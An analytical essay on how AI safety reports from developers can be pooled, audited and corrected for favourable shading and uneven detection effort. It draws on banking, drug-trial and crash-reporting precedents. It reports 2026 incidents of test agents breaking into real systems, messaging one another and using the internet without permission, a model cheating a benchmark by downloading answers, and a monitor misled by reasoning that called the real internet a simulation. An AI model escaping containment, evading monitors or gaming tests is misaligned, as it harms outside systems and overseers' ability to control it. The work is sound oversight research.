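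corrected average = average of all reports + (1/*m*) × Σ(*a*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)

The sum covers only the audited developers. If the audits are accurate and these developers are chosen at random after filing their reports, their average gap will, on average, equal the average gap across the whole pool. The analyst doesn't need to know whether a gap came from a slanted report or an unusual test setup, or why a developer slanted a report.

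None of the statistical methods could detect uniform shading, but it is the easiest kind to correct. If each of the seven developers in the invented pool subtracts three percentage points from its result, the reported average is 8 per cent. An audit of any one developer would find the three-point gap, and adding that gap to the reported average would give the true average of 11 per cent.

Uneven shading is harder. When only F and G shade their results, the reported average is 8.6 per cent. F has hidden nine points and G eight. If the pool audits three of the seven developers, there are 35 possible draws:

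| Audited developers include | Number of draws | Correction, points | Corrected average, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither F nor G | 10 | 0 | 8.6 |
| F but not G | 10 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| G but not F | 10 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Both F and G | 5 | 5.7 | 14.2 |

The corrected averages have a mean of 11 across all 35 possible draws, but the pool gets only one draw. There is a 29 per cent chance that the draw misses both developers who shade their results, and the audit then seems to confirm the false average. If the draw includes both, the correction is too large, because it applies the two-thirds rate of shading found in the audit to the unaudited developers.

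An estimate that uses the developers' reports is typically off by about 1.8 points. In this pool, ignoring the reports and averaging the three audited rates would be more accurate, with a typical error of 0.6 points. The reports improve the estimate only if the gaps between reported and true rates vary less across developers than the true rates do.

The pool can avoid most of this problem by auditing some runs from every developer instead of every run from a few. Suppose each developer submits its 400 transcripts with a verdict on each, and F and G got their low rates by marking harmful runs as harmless, 36 in F's case and 32 in G's. An evaluator regrades 50 random transcripts from each developer, or 350 in total, compared with 1,200 for full audits of three developers. The evaluator has about a 0.6 per cent chance of finding none of F's false labels and about a 1.2 per cent chance of finding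 none of G's. The chance of finding none from either developer is below one in 10,000. The typical error in the corrected average falls to about 0.7 points.

Regrading catches only mislabelled transcripts. If F had used a gentle test setup and graded the answers correctly, the evaluator would agree with every verdict. To detect the gentle setup, the evaluator would have to rerun a random sample of the questions using the pool's reference setup.

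The evaluator also needs a complete list of runs to sample from. Anthropic's July search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth break-in, so sampling from the transcripts in that search could not have revealed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

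Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic initially found one harmful run in 23,500. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have about a 4 per cent chance of including one. An evaluator should instead examine everything that automatic searches flag, then sample from the rest to estimate how many such events the searches miss.

### Cost, access and the evaluator's own mistakes

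Deep assessments take a lot of skilled work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Repeating it at seven developers would take almost four people a year, to answer a single question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) assigns six people to OpenAI for four months, or two years of one person's work.

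People who can do this work may be scarcer than money. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that each of METR's three main lines of research could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A pool could have less-specialised staff regrade ordinary transcripts so that its experts can inspect unusual incidents and check that the records are complete.

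Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is harder to solve with money. METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it access and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator that offends the developer of a closed model risks losing the access it needs for the next assessment.

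A law could reduce this dependence by requiring developers to give access to evaluators chosen by someone else. Even without a law, a pool could announce its participants before the work begins, so that nobody could withdraw silently. Developers have a legitimate security concern, because every outsider with access is another target for hackers. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

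Relying on one evaluator also lets its mistakes affect every result. If its grader misses two points of harm at each developer, the corrected average will be two points too low, no matter how many transcripts the evaluator checks. All four of Anthropic's break-ins, for example, happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, where a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated models connected to the internet.

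Access alone doesn't prevent such errors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has said expertise and repeatable tests also matter. A second evaluator could regrade a random fifth of the first one's transcripts, 70 of the 350 in the invented pool, without seeing the original verdicts. If the second evaluator is more accurate, perhaps because human experts read every answer, the pool can add the average gap between the two evaluators' verdicts to the first evaluator's results, as it did with the developers' results. If both use the same faulty grader, they will agree and the error will remain.

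## How much do contributors with a stake shade their reports?

A pool can probably manage with confidential sharing and some statistical adjustment if developers shade their reports only slightly, but it needs audits or outside measurement if they shade heavily. To tell how much they shade, a researcher needs a second source for the same fact, such as another party's report, a complete record or a direct measurement. AI safety pools rarely have one, so the best figures come from banking, medicine and pollution control.

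### Fifteen banks and the same loans

Several banks often share a large loan to one company. Under Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation, a large bank can use its own model to estimate the chance that the borrower will default. The lower the estimate, the less capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) the bank must hold against the loan. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains by making its borrowers look safe.

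Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates that 15 banks gave American regulators for the same loans in the same quarter. The data covered 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013, but only loans reported by at least two banks could be compared. For each loan, they measured how far above or below the median each bank's estimate was. One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median and another's averaged 69 per cent above it. If banks disagreed only at random, each bank's average would be close to the median.

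The banks with the least capital, which had the most to gain from reporting low risk, tended to report the lowest risk. If a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates of the chance of default were on average 0.07 percentage points lower. The median estimate was 0.7 per cent. When Plosser and Santos weighted loans by size, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was about one percentage point. That gap matters because lowering an estimate from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent cuts the capital a typical loan requires by about a sixth.

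A bank's estimates also tended to be lower, relative to its peers', when its own capital was lower. A relaxed attitude to risk could innocently lead a bank to hold little capital and make optimistic estimates, but a fixed attitude can't explain this change over time. The pattern was stronger for large and risky loans, where underestimating saves more capital, and for privately owned borrowers, about whom outsiders know less. The estimates of low-capital banks also explained less of the variation in interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks set their prices using information they left out of their reports.

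The comparison's main weakness is that it measures each bank against other banks' estimates. If all 15 had understated risk by the same proportion, Plosser and Santos would have found no difference, just as an analyst finds none when all seven hypothetical developers subtract three points. They cite a study of actual defaults in Germany by Behn and colleagues. German banks gave lower risk estimates to loans whose capital requirement depended on the bank's own model than to loans under a standard rule, yet the loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often.

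Some of the disagreement between banks has causes other than shading, so it would be wrong to treat the whole 25 per cent as dishonesty. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) also found large differences among nine American banks, but only a few of the banks set their default estimates systematically high or low. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to differences in banks' credit models and private information.

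Shading grew with the need for a good result. In an AI pool, a developer whose model is just short of a threshold that would delay its release has more reason to shade than one whose model is far from it. A pool with a limited audit budget could first audit the developers whose models are just short of such a threshold.

### The full file on antidepressants

To sell a medicine in the United States, a drug company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials it intends to rely on. It states in advance how it will analyse each trial, then hands over the results and the raw data. Doctors mostly see only the trials that appear in journals.

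*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the published results for 12 antidepressants with the FDA's files, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The lead author is Erick Turner, not the Turner who wrote on modelling bias.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Journal agreed with the FDA | Journal presented the trial as positive | Unpublished |
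|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the published articles, 94 per cent of trials appeared positive, compared with 51 per cent according to the FDA. In the 11 trials that journals wrongly presented as positive, the drug had failed on the measure the company had chosen in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favourable result.

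The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's files. The inflation for each of the 12 drugs was between 11 and 69 per cent. Most of the average inflation came from leaving out unpublished trials. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 by the FDA's figures, so leaving out the others added about 0.06, and the way journals reported the published ones added about 0.04.

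The unpublished trials were almost as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153. Turner and colleagues needed the FDA's list to find them, because a funnel plot, which is used to look for missing small studies, would have worked poorly.

They could not determine whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They studied only whether the drugs worked, so their figures don't show how companies report harm.

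The reporting of antidepressant trials has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47 per cent of the unsuccessful trials, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, which was still about a fifth of the true benefit. Requirements to register trials and report their results, introduced from 2005, may explain the improvement, and supporters of compulsory reporting can fairly cite this case. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, and there were only 30 of them.

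Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, covers many more drugs, as well as medical devices, but had no complete record to check the studies against. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of sponsored studies would. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second. Only four papers compared results on harm, the closest medical equivalent of AI safety test results, and they were too imprecise to show whether sponsorship mattered.

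Cochrane's reviewers also applied standard checklists for flaws in a study's methods. Sponsored studies did as well as the others, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the real treatment. The checklists therefore missed whatever made the sponsored results more favourable. Companies may have compared their drugs with weak alternatives, or sponsored products they already expected to work. Either way, an AI pool that corrected reports using a checklist of test methods could miss a good deal of shading.

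### Reported pollution and measured pollution

American factories estimate their own emissions of toxic chemicals and report them to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with readings from government air monitors. Factories had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls. This is weaker evidence than the FDA's files, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and neighbouring sites. Colleges that repeated auditors' readings at factories in Gujarat could be far more certain that the auditors had misreported.

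De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported figures. Benford's law predicts that in many collections of numbers that vary widely in size, a figure begins with the digit *d* with probability

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of figures should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Made-up numbers tend not to follow this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow it either, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that factories were probably not reporting accurate estimates. Careless guesses and rounding can also produce odd digits, so the mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues later used the same law to argue that the lead figures had become more reliable, in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014).

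The digit test would be of little use to an AI safety pool. Seven percentages are far too few to test, and the test misses consistent understatement. If every factory multiplied its true emissions by 0.7, the reports would still follow Benford's law.

### What Cruise told its regulators

The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023 is unusual because investigators later established what the company knew when it filed each report. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and examined over 200,000 documents, and Cruise published the firm's findings. The review found that by the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew the car had dragged the pedestrian, including some who briefed officials that day. Cruise's staff planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and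 nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

Cruise gave the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, the same day. But its written report left out the dragging, and so did a second report on 11 October. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement, records that Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November. By then California had suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars. Anyone who pooled only the written reports would have underestimated the crash's severity for a month, even though the regulator had the video.

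The fines came to about $2.1 million:

- **California's utilities regulator:** $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. Claims Journal reported that this was the maximum. Cruise had earlier offered $75,000, which the regulator, the CPUC, asked it to justify.
- **NHTSA:** $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.
- **Federal prosecutors:** $500,000 for the false record.

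Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did. Its chief executive and several other senior people also left.

It is clear that Cruise omitted information, but less clear that it meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, though Welch (2024) points out in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Cruise had paid for the review. Ten months after the review, Cruise nevertheless accepted responsibility for the criminal charge over its false record, and that charge included intent to influence the investigation. In return, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California agreed to defer the case.

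By the time Cruise settled with NHTSA in September 2024, it had also reviewed its other crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Calculating a rate from those four would require the total number of reports Cruise had filed. The case is weak evidence of how often companies omit such facts, since it is known only because the omission was discovered.

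### Private tests and published scores

Some of the best evidence of favourable selection in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on about two million of these comparisons. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

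Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. If chance errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the best of two scores is 0.56*σ* too high on average, the best of ten about 1.5*σ*, and the best of 27 about 2*σ*.

Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Their simulations are less convincing, because one part of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

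Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from the noise. Arena also said that any company may test as many private versions as capacity allows, and that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this doesn't address the main problem, because companies can still use the scores to choose which version to release and hide the other scores.

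Singh and colleagues have a stake too, because eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the site. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed their model to users less often than rivals' models.

The same method would work on a safety test. Suppose a developer's model misbehaves in 11 per cent of runs, and the developer repeats a 400-run test several times and reports only the lowest result. The lowest of ten results would average just under 9 per cent, and the lowest of 27 about 8 per cent. If all seven developers in the invented pool ran the test 27 times and reported only the lowest result, their average would fall by about three points. That is the same drop as if each had subtracted three points, though none would have reported a false number. Arena could count the private versions on its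 site, but outsiders usually can't count the tests a developer runs on its own computers.

### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can also choose whether to test a model before or after adding safeguards. Tests before safeguards show what the model could do for someone who got round them, while tests afterwards show how well the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, looked at which results companies had published.

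| Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, using versions that refused less | No |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic tests only |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | A general statement | A general statement |
| DeepSeek's R1 | No | No |

Meta said only that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", which gives an analyst nothing to pool.

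To show why both kinds of result matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions too innocuous to trigger safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions correct, % | Dangerous requests fulfilled, % |
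|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75 | 50 |
| o1 | 70–75 | Below 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | Below 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | Below 15 |

GPT-4o and o1 showed similar knowledge, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. Gemini complied about as much as o1, but o1 would be more dangerous if someone broke its safeguards. A company could therefore hide either kind of weakness by publishing only one kind of result.

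Bowen and colleagues don't show that any company did this deliberately. Anthropic published results from tests without safeguards, which usually make a model look more dangerous. The analysis covers models from 2024 and early 2025, and companies may report differently now. The analysis is better evidence that published results are hard to compare than that developers shade them.

### Answers that the Future of Life Institute takes on trust

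The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine AI companies for its Summer 2026 index, using public information and a 35-question survey of the companies on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for every earlier edition.

Not answering counts against a company directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators. It may also leave the experts with less evidence on other indicators. The experts set their own weights, so nobody can calculate how much silence lowers a company's score. The five companies that answered received the five highest overall scores, but the lowest of them, Z.ai, scored 0.88 on a scale that goes up to 4.3, while Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, scored 0.87. Companies with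 better safety practices may also be more willing to answer questions about them.

The Institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It adds that it has difficulty telling companies that disclose little from companies that do little. Under these rules, a company can lose marks for silence but not for an exaggeration that nobody exposes. The survey therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to answer than to answer accurately. An analyst should treat the answers as further claims by the companies, even though they appear in an independent index.

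### How large is the shading in AI safety reports?

Nobody has measured how much contributors with a stake shade their reports. Where researchers have been able to compare reports with fuller records, they have repeatedly found omissions and choices that favoured the reporter. Proven falsehoods are rarer, perhaps partly because they are harder to prove. Cruise's video contradicted its written report, and LIBOR investigators had traders' messages, but outsiders who read an AI safety report usually have nothing comparable to check it against.

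There is some evidence that frontier developers' public reports look better than their internal ones. METR, for example, thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. But that was a change in METR's judgement, which can't be converted into percentage points.

For a rough calculation, an analyst could borrow a figure from another field. The bank with the lowest estimates was 25 per cent below its peers, and the true benefit of the older antidepressants was 24 per cent below the published one. Shading of that size would turn a true misbehaviour rate of 11 per cent into a reported rate of about 8. This is a guess and could easily be wrong, because the bank figure includes honest disagreement, the drug figure concerns benefits instead of harms, and AI developers may have more to gain from shading than either industry did.

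Developers have also published some results that make them look bad. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 44 incidents in METR's collection. Anthropic also reported its models' break-ins, including the fourth, which its first search had missed. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's models, it reported that they followed an operator's instructions slightly better than its own o3 did.

Anthropic searched for break-ins because OpenAI had just disclosed one of its own. The incidents in the system cards are stronger evidence of candour because Anthropic apparently volunteered them, but they still show only what the company was willing to publish.

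A pool could measure shading by copying the FDA's system. Developers would register each test before running it and keep the results of every run. An outside evaluator would then repeat a random sample of the tests with the developer's own setup, so that differences in setup could not explain a gap between their results. The developer and the evaluator would each need about 1,500 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one developer had reported a rate of 8 per cent instead of 11. Detecting the same average understatement across seven developers would take about 215 runs per developer on each side, because chance errors largely cancel out when the results are averaged. Like regrading, repeating the tests would not detect that a developer had chosen an easy setup.

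## Do incident counts measure incidents or the effort to find them?

A developer that never shades a report can still give a pool the wrong number of incidents, because it can report only the ones it finds. The number of reports is the product of four things:

reports = runs × incidents per run × share detected × share reported

The last two together make up the reporting fraction. Suppose a pool receives 10 reports one year and 30 the next. A reader couldn't tell from the pool alone whether models had become three times as likely to misbehave, developers had run them three times as often, or better monitoring had raised the share of incidents detected from 20 to 60 per cent.

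Between 16 July and 9 September 2026, the public learned of at least seven cases in which AI models under test had broken into outside systems. The companies and their testers explained how they found most of these cases, so we can see how much of the surge in reports came from looking for incidents.

### The disclosures of July to September 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't yet know whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the models were its own and had been looking for the answers to a hacking test they were taking.

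According to OpenAI's later technical report, a team noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test, which they decided not to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software store, and they took it offline, but cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI did not link its models to the incident at Hugging Face until 20 July, after it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Someone has to recognise an incident before it can be counted, and the leaders responsible for recognising incidents hadn't understood what the agents' messages meant.

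Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

More disclosures followed in August. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that agents in one of its exercises had targeted real people and organisations. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test run by the outside testing firm Irregular. Meta's case came out through the press, in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which relied on people familiar with the incident. Meta then confirmed the incident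 and promised a full account (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

| Made public | Whose models | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI later linked it to its own models |
| 30 July | Anthropic, three incidents | Anthropic searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
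| 4 August | Anthropic and OpenAI, tested by AISI | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers |
| 4 August | OpenAI, tested by Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| 5 August | Meta | Journalists reported it and Meta confirmed it |
| Early August | Moonshot AI | Frontier Security, a testing firm, published its findings |
| 9 September | Anthropic, a fourth incident | Anthropic found records that its July search had missed |

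Moonshot's case may not belong on the list. Its Kimi K3 model downloaded the answers to a test from GitHub, which the test environment had left accessible. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) groups this with the other companies' incidents. But the model didn't attack anyone, and ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* treats it as a failure of the test, not an escape. The number of developers that had incidents that summer is therefore three or four, depending on how "incident" is defined.

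The incidents were also disclosed out of order. The first happened in January but was the last to become public, in September. A graph of incidents by disclosure date would show none in the first half of the year and then a sudden rise.

### What Anthropic's searches did to the count and the rate

In August, Anthropic found the January incident, a single run, in transcripts its July search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including logs from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

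| Stage | Records searched | Incidents | Runs involved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July search | 141,006 runs | 3 | 6 | 1 in 23,501 |
| After the August find | 141,006 runs plus the missed set | 4 | 7 | Depends on the size of the missed set |
| Wider search | About 481 million transcripts | 4 | 7 | About 1 in 69 million |

From the first row to the last, the count rises by a third and the rate falls by a factor of about 2,900. The models' behaviour hadn't changed, since all four incidents were over before Anthropic began looking. The August find's effect on the rate is unclear. It raises the rate if the missed set held fewer than about 23,500 runs and lowers it if the set held more.

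The rate in the last row is low mainly because most of those transcripts came from work in which a break-in was unlikely. Runs and transcripts are also different units, because one run can produce several transcripts. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had both a hacking task and a working internet connection. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs met both conditions, the July rate would be one in 167.

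The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain dozens of similar break-ins. But Claude never reviewed the 98 per cent of transcripts that the initial scan passed over, and an AI reviewer can be misled by what it reads. Anthropic tried one of its routine monitors on the three incidents from July. The monitor would probably have missed the most worrying one, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could see that reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed.

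In that trial, the monitor would have caught two of three known incidents, but three is too few to estimate the detection rate well, and the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent. A developer could get a more precise estimate by planting 200 realistic fake incidents in its records before a search. If the search found 160 of them, it would probably detect between 74 and 85 per cent of similar real incidents. If it also found four real incidents, the estimated total would be about five.

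### The questions Anthropic left open

In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company hadn't fully answered most of his earlier questions. He had asked what period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. He had also asked how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, which Anthropic's reply didn't address. A week after his letter, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident.

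To calculate a trend, an analyst needs to know what period a search covered and which models it included. Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025. The July search found about one harmful run every three months if it went back that far, but one or two a month if it covered only April to July 2026. The rate also depends on the mix of models. If 100,000 of the runs used older models that never broke into anything, the rate for the newer ones would be about one in 6,800.

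With those details, a search of old records could show a trend better than ordinary reporting does, because the developer searches every month's records in the same way. Ordinary reports from January and July reflect different levels of effort to find incidents.

### One incident, ten runs or 19 actions

AISI's disclosure shows how much a count depends on whether the unit is an incident, a run or an action. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and turning off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a single incident, in which agents went beyond the exercise in ten runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

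This case would add one to a pool that counts incidents and 19 to a pool that counts actions, although most of those actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Counting runs allows a fairer comparison of the models, with 21 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

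Across all models, agents misbehaved in 8 per cent of AISI's runs, about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's July search. AISI had deliberately given every agent internet access, while most of Anthropic's runs may have had none, so the gap doesn't show that AISI's agents were more prone to misbehave. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour, so its count could rise without any new incidents.

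Outsiders' incident counts can differ from a company's own. By 10 August, a tracking site called Felony Bench listed seven incidents for Anthropic, which had announced three. Some of the others may have come from AISI's exercise.

### One testing firm, three developers

Irregular built the test environments in six of the seven break-ins: all four of Anthropic's, Meta's, and the OpenAI incident disclosed on 4 August. In each of the six, a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular told reporters that Meta's incident came from the same problem as Anthropic's. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* notes that the OpenAI incident closely resembled one of Anthropic's. In both, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

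The six incidents are still evidence about the models, because all three companies' models attacked real systems when they had the chance. But the incidents aren't independent evidence of how often developers lose control of a test, because a developer that hired a different firm could have had no such incidents even if its model would have behaved just as badly.

Anthropic and OpenAI shared a testing firm, Irregular, which also helped spread the discovery. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about another one. The chain probably began when a notice from Hugging Face helped OpenAI identify its own models, which led Anthropic to search and then alert Irregular. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the public count for the summer might have been much lower.

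Most of the surge in reports therefore seems to reflect more searching. Some of it may still reflect more capable models, since OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which weaker models might not have found. A fixed test compares models' behaviour better because every model faces the same scrutiny. Anthropic built a simulation of a faulty hacking exercise and measured how often each model did something severely harmful. Opus 4.6 did so in 21 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 in 82 per cent, but the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in only 33 per cent. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the simulation provoked bad behaviour, but they suggest that the problem got worse and then better, which the incident reports couldn't have shown.

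### How public databases count

Most public counts of AI incidents start from news reports. In the AI Incident Database, editors group reports about the same event under one number. *Incident 1627* (2026) covers one of three incidents that Anthropic announced in July and links to 16 reports, two from Anthropic and the rest from news outlets. The editors gave the other two incidents their own numbers. Anthropic hadn't said when each incident happened, so the editors dated each one 30 July, the day of the announcement. A monthly plot of the database therefore shows a cluster in July that includes break-ins from earlier in the year.

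The database's founder writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that, after eight years, companies and governments haven't contributed their own records as he had hoped. Companies fear that people suing them could obtain a written account of the harm, so many keep complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. The database therefore depends heavily on what becomes public through other channels.

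The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses an automated system to track AI incidents in the news. A news service groups about 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models classify some of these as AI incidents or as "hazards" that could lead to one. The system adds new articles to an event for four days. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, articles that appear later "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event". An incident that stays in the news can therefore be counted more than once.

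Counting the monitor's entries for the summer of 2026 would suggest that Meta had more incidents than Anthropic. The monitor has two entries for Anthropic's three July incidents: OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and the later *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*. It has three for Meta's single incident. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to another company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the break-in with an unrelated court ruling.

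If journalists become more interested in AI break-ins, they will report smaller ones, and both databases will grow even if break-ins don't become more common. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* partly avoids this problem by comparing each topic's share of coverage instead of raw counts. This removes growth that affects all topics equally, but a topic's share can still rise because editors have lost interest in the others. In November 2024, the OECD also changed how its software classifies events, so a jump around then might come from that change.

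METR's collection of 44 agent incidents depends on how METR chose them, not on journalists. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, but it listed only the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. The count of 18 is therefore a poor measure of how often the models cheated.

### Car crashes and medical devices

Older reporting systems have the same difficulties, even where the law requires reports. In June 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The first figures for driver assistance, published a year later, covered 392 crashes. Tesla had reported 273 of them, Honda 90 and Subaru 10.

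Tesla's cars could send crash data to the company automatically, while other makers often relied on customers to tell them that a crash had happened and that the system was on. Tesla therefore looked worse partly because it learned about a larger share of its crashes. NHTSA warned that such differences in data collection affected the counts, and it had no mileage figures to convert the counts into rates.

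When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device. Airbags deploy in about 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record. Suppose two makers each have 1,000 crashes. If one learns of 18 per cent and the other hears about 2 per cent from customers, they will report 180 and 20, and the better-informed maker will look nine times as dangerous.

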